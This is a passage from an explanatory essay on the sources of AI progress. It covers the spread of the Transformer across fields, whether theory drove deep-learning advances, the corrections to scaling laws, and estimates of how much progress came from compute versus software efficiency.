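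This is a kind of integration, because researchers who test on the same images can compare and borrow methods more easily. But researchers may also choose a famous dataset over one they know is more suitable because readers will take the result more seriously, as Koch said in an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). We also don't know whether borrowing increased as AI sped up, because Koch and colleagues had too little data to find a trend.

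### The Transformer in five fields

The best evidence of merging is the spread of the Transformer, which Google researchers designed for translation in 2017. It cuts its input into tokens and represents each as a list of numbers. In every layer, the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each token $i$. It then updates the token using a weighted average of all the values:

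$$\sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists, and the weight $a_{ij}$ is large when token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key. This operation, called attention, lets the word "it", for example, take in information from the noun it refers to.

Nothing in the formula is specific to words. Researchers apply it to a picture of 224 by 224 pixels by cutting the picture into 196 squares and treating each square as a token. They can also treat short slices of sound or the amino acids in a protein as tokens, as long as they give the network each piece's position.

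| Field | System | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Original Transformer | 2017 | Beat the best earlier English–German systems by over 2 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 2020 | 4.8% word error rate on clear read speech, using only ten minutes of transcribed recordings |
| Images | Vision Transformer | 2020 | 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, about equal to the best earlier networks |
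| Proteins | AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | Typical error of about 1 ångström (roughly the width of an atom) in predicted structures, against 2.8 for the next best method |
| Robot control | RT-1 | 2022 | 97% success on more than 700 instructions it had trained on |

AlphaFold 2 had special components for geometry and for pairs of amino acids, and RT-1 used an older type of vision network to process its camera images. But all five systems relied heavily on attention, so an engineer who understood one could learn another fairly quickly.

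The Vision Transformer also needed a lot of data. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than older vision networks of similar size. It caught up after training on about 300 million images. Vision and language could therefore share a design only once someone had enough data and computing power for the general design to match the specialised one.

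### How a shared design could speed up research

Suppose five subfields each discover two improvements a year, and each improvement makes training 1.1 times as efficient. If the subfields use unrelated methods, training in each becomes $1.1^2 = 1.21$ times as efficient in a year. If they share a design and every improvement works everywhere, each subfield gets all ten, and its training becomes $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times as efficient. If only a quarter of the improvements from other subfields carry over, each subfield gets four in total, and its training becomes $1.1^4 \approx 1.5$ times as efficient.

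The benefit therefore depends on what share of improvements carry over, which may be low for small ones. Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested did not help even when moved from one Transformer code base to another. Larger ideas have carried over better. *CS-PaperSum* (2025), a dataset of paper summaries, gives the example of reinforcement learning, which began mainly in games and robotics and then spread to language.

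Shared tools may matter more than shared techniques. Transformers spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so a chip or software that does this faster helps every subfield that uses them. Manufacturers can also justify spending more on a chip that has many uses.

Researchers can reuse trained models too. Training on 53,000 hours of recordings without transcripts taught wav2vec 2.0 general patterns in speech, and ten minutes of transcribed speech were then enough to make it a usable recogniser. A small group that could never afford the first step can download the trained model and do the second. Subfields with compatible designs can also join their models, for example by connecting an image network to a language model.

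### Which came first?

Integration can explain the speed of AI progress only if it happened before the speed-up or at the same time. In the 1980s and 1990s, it roughly did. Wahle and colleagues note that researchers trained in electrical engineering brought statistical methods into language processing in the 1980s. The hidden Markov models that won DARPA's speech contests drew on decades of mathematics from outside AI. McAllester had these kinds of links in mind, and steady gains in speech recognition followed them.

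Merging looks like a weaker explanation for the advances since 2012, because most of the visible merging came after deep learning had already succeeded. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest had fallen to 2% by 2017, three years before the Vision Transformer. Vision and speech researchers had both switched to neural networks by then, but they used different designs. Language topics reached the top of the vision conference only in 2023.

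This suggests reverse causation, in which one method became so successful that everyone adopted it, and the subfields merged as a result. In their 2010 history of AI, Russell and Norvig similarly wrote that vision and robotics were rejoining mainstream AI because "tools from machine learning in particular have proved effective for many problems".

Still, causation probably ran in both directions. The Transformer combined attention, from earlier work on translation, with a 2015 method from image recognition for building very deep networks. It would have been harder to invent if language researchers had ignored vision. Protein structure is the clearest case of a field that gained by importing a method. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, in 2018, used a type of network from image recognition. The second switched to attention and was far more accurate, but DeepMind changed many other parts of the system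 at the same time, so we can't say how much of the gain came from attention.

Merging with other disciplines is a less convincing explanation. Language researchers produced the Transformer and then the large language models behind much of AI's recent progress, while citing linguistics less and their own field more. Fast progress evidently did not require close contact with the sciences of language and mind. The lack of contact may not have helped either, since computing power grew enormously over the same period.

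If a common design did speed up AI, part of the speedup can happen only once. A subfield may improve suddenly when it moves from a specialised method to the Transformer, but it can't make that move again. A forecaster who extends the trend through such a jump will overestimate later progress. The subfields will still benefit from sharing later improvements, chips and trained models for as long as their designs stay similar.

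### The opposing view: a narrower field explores less

Koch and Peterson's charge that benchmarks narrowed AI has a counterpart for integration, because subfields that share one method have stopped exploring others. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this by using software to sort AI papers posted online up to August 2020 into 557 topics. One of their measures of diversity was

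$$\sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is topic $i$'s share of the research and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. The measure is high when researchers divide their work among many unrelated topics.

The diversity of topics in AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. Klinger and colleagues found a similar result when they changed how they selected papers and identified topics. So deep learning first broadened AI, as people found new uses for it. The later levelling-off is weaker evidence of narrowing than the paper's title suggests. The measures are also relative, and 60% of the papers appeared after 2018, so a minority topic could lose share and still have more people working on it than before.

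Klinger and colleagues also found that research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics and received about twice as many citations, so it could lead the rest of the field toward the same topics. The difference in range is less certain, though, because when they compared 188 organisations and allowed for how much each published, it was small enough to be due to chance in 13 of 18 versions of the analysis.

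They attribute the narrowing to a feedback loop. Graphics chips happened to suit neural networks, whose success attracted money for more chips, software and data, which made neural networks more attractive. Because these shared tools speed up work on the dominant method, they make every alternative relatively slower and more expensive. An alternative might be better in the long run and still go undeveloped, because no single company would get enough of the benefit to justify paying for the work.

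Something similar may be happening in the natural sciences. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics that scientists collectively study shrinks by nearly 5%.

The history of neural networks is the best argument for keeping some variety in methods. Researchers discovered the main method for training them in 1969, reinvented it in the 1980s and could not use it at full scale until the 2010s. In between, only a minority kept working on neural networks. If vision, speech and language researchers had all settled on the leading methods of 2005, fewer people would have been ready to use graphics chips and large datasets when they became available, and the advances of 2012 might have come later.

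## Tracing individual advances: how much came from theory?

The researchers who kept working on neural networks in the 1990s had less theory behind their methods than their rivals did, but in 2012 their methods performed better. This counts against the idea that better theory sped up AI. Russell and Norvig wrote only that theoretical understanding and working systems had improved together, which would be true whether theory led to better systems or people worked out the theory afterwards to explain existing systems.

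Twelve well-known advances give a rough picture of how much came from theory. Theory may have predicted an idea before anyone tried it, guided its design or explained it later, and some ideas still have no explanation. Hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks and support vector machines are the strongest cases for theory before 2010. The other nine are methods and findings that became widely used in deep learning. These are famous successes rather than a random sample, so the contrast between the two groups matters more than the exact counts.

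### Three methods that came from mathematics

Most of the mathematics behind hidden Markov models existed before speech researchers adopted them. In the late 1960s, Leonard Baum and colleagues developed a way to fit these models to data and proved that each pass through the data never worsens the fit. Engineers could rely on this guarantee when they added recordings and retrained.

The theory that helped was about probability, not language. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (Hayes, 2012) describes how IBM researchers applied these statistical ideas to translation. Their program ignored grammar and meaning and counted which French words tended to appear opposite which English ones. It matched "not" with "pas" and "ne", which together form the usual French negation. Chinook, the program that became world checkers champion in 1994, similarly relied on deep search and a table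 of 444 billion endgame positions, with very little knowledge of how people play. Theories of how people think or use language contributed little, even in this period.

Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl set out in a 1988 book, are a clearer success for theory. Suppose a doctor wants to reason about 30 diseases and symptoms, each either present or absent. A complete table of probabilities would need about a billion numbers. Pearl represented direct influences as arrows between the variables, so that

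$$P(x_1,\dots,x_{30}) = \prod_{i=1}^{30} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

If each variable has at most three parents, 240 numbers are enough. The theory specifies when this shortcut is valid and how to update the probabilities after a new observation.

Support vector machines came from statistical learning theory, which came close to specifying the method. The theory studies when a model that fits its training examples will also work on new ones. Its central idea is capacity, roughly how flexibly a class of models can fit any set of labels. The theory guarantees that training error is a good guide to error on new examples, whatever the data, if and only if capacity is finite (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). The guarantee gets stronger as capacity falls. A support vector machine separates two categories with the boundary that leaves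 the widest gap between them, because wide gaps imply low capacity even when the data have thousands of dimensions.

One objection is that this theory covered only the easy part. Zachary Lipton, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), points out that the older methods depended on features designed by hand, such as summaries of the edges in an image. Practitioners used to say that one great feature mattered far more than any difference between algorithms, but no theory explained what made a feature great.

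### Networks that could memorise noise

Learning theory gave a poor forecast for large neural networks. The formula for scoring $k$ models fixed in advance also applies to training, if $k$ is the number of models that training could produce and $n$ is the number of training examples. A network with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each has up to $2^{52.8\text{ million}}$ possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the formula guarantees that the error on new images is within about 1,900 percentage points of the training error. This guarantee is correct but useless, because the two error rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points.

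Theorists could still hope that real networks were much less flexible than this count implies. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled "truck", then trained the same networks with the same settings.

| Network | Labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
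|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Small Inception | Random | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet | True | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Small AlexNet | Random | 99.8 | 9.9 |

On new images, the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing, which gets 10% right with ten categories. But they had memorised the training set, which took only modestly longer than learning the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network memorised 95% of more than a million random labels in 1,000 categories.

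Capacity depends on the class of models, not on the labels. The same Inception network worked well on new images when trained on true labels and failed completely when trained on random ones, so low capacity can't be the reason it worked. Regularisation, another standard explanation, discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. When Zhang and colleagues switched off two common forms of it, Inception's accuracy on true labels fell only from 89.1% to 85.8%.

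Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that other theory, some of it decades old, handles these results well. One version, called PAC-Bayes, came in 1999 from McAllester, whom Russell and Norvig quoted on the end of AI's isolation. These bounds ignore how many models training could have produced and look at how simple the chosen one is. If someone can compress the trained model to $b$ bits, then with probability $1-\delta$ its error on new examples exceeds its training error by at most roughly

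$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 images, the bound for a model that compresses to 10,000 bits is about 26 percentage points, which is loose but meaningful. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels must store at least 166,000 bits, so its bound is over 100 points. The formula therefore distinguishes between these two cases, which was not possible using capacity alone.

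Wilson's bound does not explain why training finds compressible models, or why such models can fit real images. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that many recent explanations hide this gap. According to these explanations, training favors "simple" models, which sounds like a familiar principle, but no theorem links the properties they call simple to success on new data. Wilson's bound is a theorem, so the criticism applies less to the bound than to the claim that it explains deep learning.

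Engineers made networks larger because larger networks scored better, even though the best-known theory of the time implied that they shouldn't. They did not use these bounds to decide what to build.

### The parts of a deep learning system

Backpropagation, the main method for training neural networks, is the chain rule of calculus applied backwards from the network's error. Changing each of AlexNet's 60 million parameters separately to see how the error changes would take 60 million runs of the network for a single update. Backpropagation gets the same information with about as much computation as three runs. The method came from mathematics, but its success was not predicted mathematically. As Nguyen notes, simple examples suggest that following the slope of the error should leave a large network stuck at a poor solution.

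Kyunghyun Cho, another researcher interviewed by Goldblum and colleagues, gives the best example of theory helping later. In the early 1990s researchers worked out that the training signal can vanish in deep networks because it is multiplied by a factor at every layer. If the factor is 0.5, only about a millionth of the signal survives 20 layers. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, keep the factor close to 1. ResNet made these connections standard in 2015. But its inventors checked their ordinary deep networks for vanishing signals and concluded that this was probably not why those networks were hard to train, so the theory pointed to a good design, though perhaps for the wrong reason.

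AlexNet randomly switched off units, a technique called dropout. Geoffrey Hinton's group invented it and compared it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes so that each gene has to be useful in many combinations. Mathematical accounts of dropout came later.

The original explanation for why batch normalization works turned out to be doubtful. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced the method in 2015 and reported that an image network using it reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. It rescales each unit's signal to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across a batch of examples. Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that every update to one layer shifts the inputs of the next, which then has to readjust, and that rescaling would keep those inputs steady.

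Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by undoing the supposed benefit. They added random noise after each rescaling in a network with batch normalization, and changed the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the inputs to each layer less steady than in a network without batch normalization. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than one with none. The same noise stopped the network without batch normalization from training at all.

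Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the parameters change, so training can safely take larger steps. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, a paper from the same month, suggested that the method works because it lets training adjust the length and direction of a unit's weights separately. Three years after batch normalization appeared, almost everyone used it, but researchers still disagreed about why it worked.

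Adam, the 2014 optimizer that AdamW is based on, keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient (the slope of the error) and a running average $v$ of its square. It changes the parameter by about $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so parameters with small gradients still move. The paper that introduced Adam included a proof that it would reach the best solution on a class of simple problems. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and constructed a simple problem on which Adam converges to the wrong answer. People kept using Adam because it worked on the problems they cared about. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still lists its advantage over simpler optimizers for language models as unexplained.

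A little of the Transformer's design came from theory. Its attention formula divides by $\sqrt{d}$ because multiplying two random lists of $d$ numbers and adding up the results typically gives a total of about $\sqrt{d}$ in size, and very large totals would make training difficult. The designers settled most other choices by experiment. Noam Shazeer, one of the designers, later proposed SwiGLU and other activation functions, and wrote of them that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

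Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, owe much more to theory. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues borrowed an idea from the physics of gases. If noise destroys an image in many tiny steps, a simple random step can reverse each one, and a network can learn which step to use. The theory came before any good images. Five years later, Jonathan Ho and colleagues matched the best rival methods, partly by dropping the weights that theory had assigned to different noise levels in the training objective, which made the images look better.

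### Scaling laws: a regularity found by experiment

Scaling laws are the closest thing to prediction in deep learning, but nobody derived them from theory. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss, the error in predicting the next token. With model size and data chosen well, loss was proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute, so ten times the compute cut loss by about 11%. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude.

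Simon and colleagues compare such power laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases, which people also found by measurement before they could explain them. Many researchers have proposed reasons for the power laws, but no theory can reliably predict their exponents in realistic settings.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most of a larger compute budget on bigger models, with the best model size growing as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is compute. With 1,000 times the compute, the model would be about 155 times as large but trained on only 6.5 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

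In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and got a different answer. They fitted the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. With their constants, Gopher lost 0.05 by being too small and 0.25 by having too little text. The cheapest improvement was therefore more text. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, and minimising the loss for a fixed budget gives a best model size proportional to $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, or about $C^{0.5}$. Model size and data should grow at the same rate.

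They tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute. Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60%.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to learning rates. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually and finish training when it is close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run and used the loss partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs. A model stopped halfway performs worse than one whose schedule was planned to end there, so this method underestimated how well models trained on less text could perform.

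That explanation was itself mostly wrong. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and corrected one difference at a time. They found three main causes:

- Kaplan's count of compute left out the network's final layer, which takes a large share of the work in small models.
- The warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises from zero, was too long for small models.
- The optimizer settings were not tuned separately for each model size.

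After these corrections, the results agreed with Chinchilla's, and the learning-rate schedule made little difference. Researchers at Epoch AI found that the constants in the Chinchilla paper's formula fitted the paper's own data badly, though better-fitting constants also gave an exponent of about 0.5.

For two years, developers of the largest models followed a rule that came from badly controlled experiments on small models. A derivation from accepted principles might have exposed the mistake, but none existed, and researchers found it only by running a larger set of experiments.

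### Learning rates that carry over from small models

Theory has replaced a lot of expensive trial and error in tuning training settings such as the learning rate. The best learning rate for a small network is usually too high for a wide one, which has more units in each layer, so tuning on a small model can give the wrong value for a large one. Tuning directly on the large model requires paying for many large training runs.

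Greg Yang and colleagues worked out rules, called the Maximal Update Parameterization (muP), for how the learning rate should change with a network's width. For a layer in the middle of a network trained with Adam, the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Each unit adds up signals from the $n$ units below it, multiplying each signal by a weight.
2. The weights start out random, so the signals partly cancel and the total grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Starting with weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ keeps it steady.
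3. A training update pushes all $n$ weights in directions that reinforce each other, so the change in the total grows as $n$.
4. The learning rate must therefore shrink as $1/n$ to keep the change steady.

If the best learning rate for this layer is 0.004 in a network 256 units wide, it should be about 0.00025 in one 4,096 units wide.

In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings to train one with 6.7 billion. It beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and all the tuning cost only 7% as much as the final training run. Trying just ten settings on the large model would have cost 1,000%. (The new model also encoded word positions differently, which may explain part of its better score, but not the saving.)

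Even here the theory is incomplete. It describes networks as their width approaches infinity, and Simon and colleagues note that it doesn't fully explain how well the rules work at the widths people use.

### How the twelve advances compare

| Advance | What theory did first | What it left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov models | Guided the design | Why they worked when speech breaks their assumptions |
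| Bayesian networks | Predicted the idea | Little |
| Support vector machines | Predicted the idea | What makes a good feature |
| Backpropagation | Guided the design | Why it rarely gets stuck |
| Residual connections | Guided the design, possibly for the wrong reason | How much they owe to stronger training signals |
| Dropout | Little; explanations came later | How much each explanation accounts for |
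| Batch normalization | Offered a reason that later failed a test | Which newer explanation is right |
| Adam | Guided the design, with a faulty proof | Its advantage on language models |
| Transformer | Settled a few details | Most of its success |
| Diffusion models | Predicted the idea | Why simpler training gave better images |
| Scaling laws | Little | The exponents |
| muP | Predicted the idea | Why it works so well at ordinary widths |

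Theory predicted or clearly guided all three older methods, but only about half of the deep learning methods. The Transformer and scaling laws, which probably mattered most for recent language models, are among those that drew least on theory. On this evidence, a modest version of Russell and Norvig's claim about the 1990s and 2000s fits that period much better than the years since 2012.

### The alchemy dispute

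In December 2017 Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for work he had done with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In his speech he said that machine learning had become alchemy, full of methods that worked for reasons nobody understood. He gave batch normalization as one example.

Yann LeCun, who had developed LeNet and was then leading AI research at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering almost always comes before theory, as the telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory was dangerous, because it had already led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favor of methods with guarantees, even though neural networks worked well in practice.

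The record partly supports LeCun. In the late 1990s, neural networks and support vector machines both got only about 1% of MNIST digits wrong. But networks like AlexNet needed graphics chips that weren't available until later, so the preference for theory probably delayed deep learning by much less than ten years.

In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigor they mainly meant better experiments, "not more mathematical theories". They complained that empirical work had come to mean "beating benchmarks" when it should mean controlled experiments that explain how a system behaves. They also admitted that one of their examples of fragile training was an ordinary software bug that rounded one of Adam's settings from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero.

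In 2017 two prominent researchers thought the field lacked the habit that Russell and Norvig had credited with speeding it up. The noisy batch normalization experiment, published five months later, was the kind of work they wanted. It corrected a popular belief, but engineers had already been benefiting from batch normalization for three years.

### Theory in 2026

Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that in deep learning, testing substitutes for understanding. Designers had to understand their methods when better performance required a better algorithm, but needed to understand less once more data and compute reliably improved the same methods. Nguyen makes an exception for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because good benchmark scores can't establish what a powerful system will never do.

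Simon and colleagues are more hopeful about theory, though they accept that it "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They expect a theory that resembles physics, with equations for averages over a whole network, and they think parts of it already exist. One part concerns the learning rate $\eta$. On a simple bowl-shaped error surface with curvature $\lambda$, each training step multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the distance grows if $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In experiments that used the whole training set at every step, the curvature of real networks' error surfaces rose to about $2/\eta$ and then stayed there. Researchers can now explain in some detail why it stops rising, but not why it rises.

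Like LeCun, they note that engineers built aeroplanes before anyone had a good theory of flight, but they add that the theory then helped engineers build better ones. Their ten open problems for the next decade include predicting scaling exponents before training any models and working out what makes a good optimizer.

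## Statistical estimates: how much progress came from compute and how much from software

A better method, whether it comes from theory or from trial and error, should reduce the training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers use this to split AI progress into growth in training compute and everything that lets a model perform better with the same amount of compute.

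### Effective compute

If a better optimizer lets a model reach the same error with half the training compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. In the simplest version of the method, gains from separate improvements multiply. Together they give a total gain $G$ relative to some starting year, and

$$\text{effective compute} = G \times C,$$

where $C$ is the training compute a developer really uses. Suppose a developer trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP and software 20 times as efficient as that of 2020. Matching that model with 2020 software would take $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Software progress is the yearly growth in $G$.

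Many papers call this algorithmic progress. A researcher who worked on several of the estimates reviewed them for Epoch AI in 2026 and considers that name misleading, because much of the gain may come from better data.

### The compute needed to match AlexNet

The simpler method is to choose a fixed score and track how much compute models need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet's score on ImageNet, 79.1% with five guesses per image. They trained later networks from public code and measured the compute each one used until it matched AlexNet. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them.

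By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the images and did half as much computation on each pass. A 44-fold gain over seven years works out to about 1.7-fold a year. Chips improved about 11-fold over the same period, if they followed the original Moore's law.

The figure depends on some arbitrary details. AlexNet was within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its inventors had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly in the newer networks. This often made those networks look 2 to 4 times as efficient but hardly changed their final accuracy.

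Hernandez and Brown still think 44 is probably too low, because the count starts only once a network has reached the score. It leaves out the advance made by AlexNet, whose result older methods could perhaps have matched only with vastly more compute. Progress was also faster on some other tasks. In translation, the Transformer matched a 2014 network with 61 times less compute, an efficiency gain of almost fourfold a year.

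For recent language models, the same method gives much higher figures. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, drew lines through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. One reader objected in a comment that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, account for most of this fall. Their developers are widely thought to have used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient software, so almost any later model looks like a great advance over them.

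Epoch AI gives an extreme example of this problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. This gap more likely reflects a difference in the quality of the two companies' software at the same time than a month of software progress. A fivefold gain every month would compound to $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

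The method also measures how quickly others can catch up with an existing model, which may be easier than building a better one. A small model can learn from a large model's answers, and researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT.

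### A scaling law that improves with the year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical model instead, so that they could learn from every model in their data and not only the most efficient. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published or newly measured scores for predicting text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older collection. They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that better software makes a model behave as if it were larger and had more training text:

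$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_{\text{param}}}}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta_{\text{data}}}}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)}$$

- $L$, $N$ and $D$ are the loss, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, as before.
- $Y$ is the model's publication date, and $Y_0$ is a fixed reference year.
- $A$ and $B$ set the size of the errors due to a limited model and limited data. They differ between benchmarks.
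- $\alpha_{\text{param}}$ and $\beta_{\text{data}}$ set how quickly those errors shrink as the model and its data grow.
- $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ set how quickly the errors shrink over time if the model and its data stay the same size.

Ho and colleagues dropped Chinchilla's constant $E$, the loss that no model can remove, because their data were too noisy to estimate it. They found that dropping it made little difference to the result.

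To turn the fitted numbers into a rate, they asked how much larger a model would have to be to gain as much as it gains from a year of better software. The model's effective size doubles every

$$T_N = \frac{\alpha_{\text{param}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}}}\ln 2,$$

and its effective data doubles every $T_D = (\beta_{\text{data}}/\beta_{\text{year}})\ln 2$. Compute is roughly $6ND$, so the two growth rates add up, and the doubling time for effective compute is

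$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N}+\frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}.$$

If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 13, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

Their estimate of $T_C$ was also 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. But the result depends on the formula. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and when they pooled the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit, the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, where the low end is equivalent to a factor of 256 a year.

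They also let the formula differ between Transformers and other designs, and estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at about 7, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. A gain of 7 amounts to nearly two years of ordinary software progress.

A more fundamental problem is that compute and software improved steadily over the same years. Few people trained a 2014 design with a 2023 budget, so there is little data on how much progress either would have produced alone.

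### From one score to many

People want more from a language model than text prediction, and these scores largely miss the skills that developers add after the first stage of training, through methods such as reinforcement learning. Other benchmarks cover those skills, but models soon score near the maximum on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty, much like the skill and difficulty in Recht and colleagues' model of ImageNet. If some models took both an old test and a new one, their scores link the two tests, so even models that never took the same test can be compared on one scale.

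After adding data on training compute, they estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with intervals ranging from 2 to 50 across families of models. A simpler regression gave a factor of 20, with an interval of 7 to 40, and comparing individual models directly gave about 10, with results from 2 to 400. In another 2025 study, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated a factor of 3 a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

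In its review, Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of software progress is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess covers all of training, including the later stages, for which there is little public data. The main argument for a fast rate is that several methods agree on it, though they share some data and assumptions. The open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU. This simple comparison implies a lower rate of 2 to 5 times a year.

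A tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models has changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet both are recognisably Transformers. Better data probably explains part of the discrepancy. Another part may come from a few design changes that help more in larger models, as experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest.

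### Dividing the credit

Because effective compute is a product, researchers compare the two factors by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If compute grows $c$ times a year and software efficiency $g$ times, software's share of the growth is

$$\frac{\ln g}{\ln g + \ln c}.$$

Suppose compute grows 4.1-fold a year, close to the doubling every six months that Ho and colleagues assumed in 2024. If software improves 3-fold a year, its share of the combined growth, measured in natural logarithms, is $1.10/(1.10+1.41)$, or about 44%. If software improves 10-fold a year, its share is about 62%.

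| Estimate | Software progress (times a year) | Interval | Software's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 44 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 | 44 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 | 56 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 62 |
| Scher's best guess | 20 | 2 to 200 | 68 |

The last two intervals are 80% ranges, and the others are 95%. The interval in the first row is wider than the original because Epoch AI recalculated it with newer data.

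Raising the rate from 3 to 10 changes the share by only 18 percentage points. Across Epoch AI's whole range, the share runs from 33% to 73%. So the estimates don't show whether compute or software contributed more, but they make it unlikely that either contributed almost nothing.

Software's share also depends on how fast compute grew. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, while Hernandez and Brown measured a 25-fold software gain in image recognition. Together, these give a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. On a log scale, software accounts for only 20% of it. For language models from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues combined a million-fold rise in compute with a 22,000-fold software gain, which makes software's share 42%. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their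 data.

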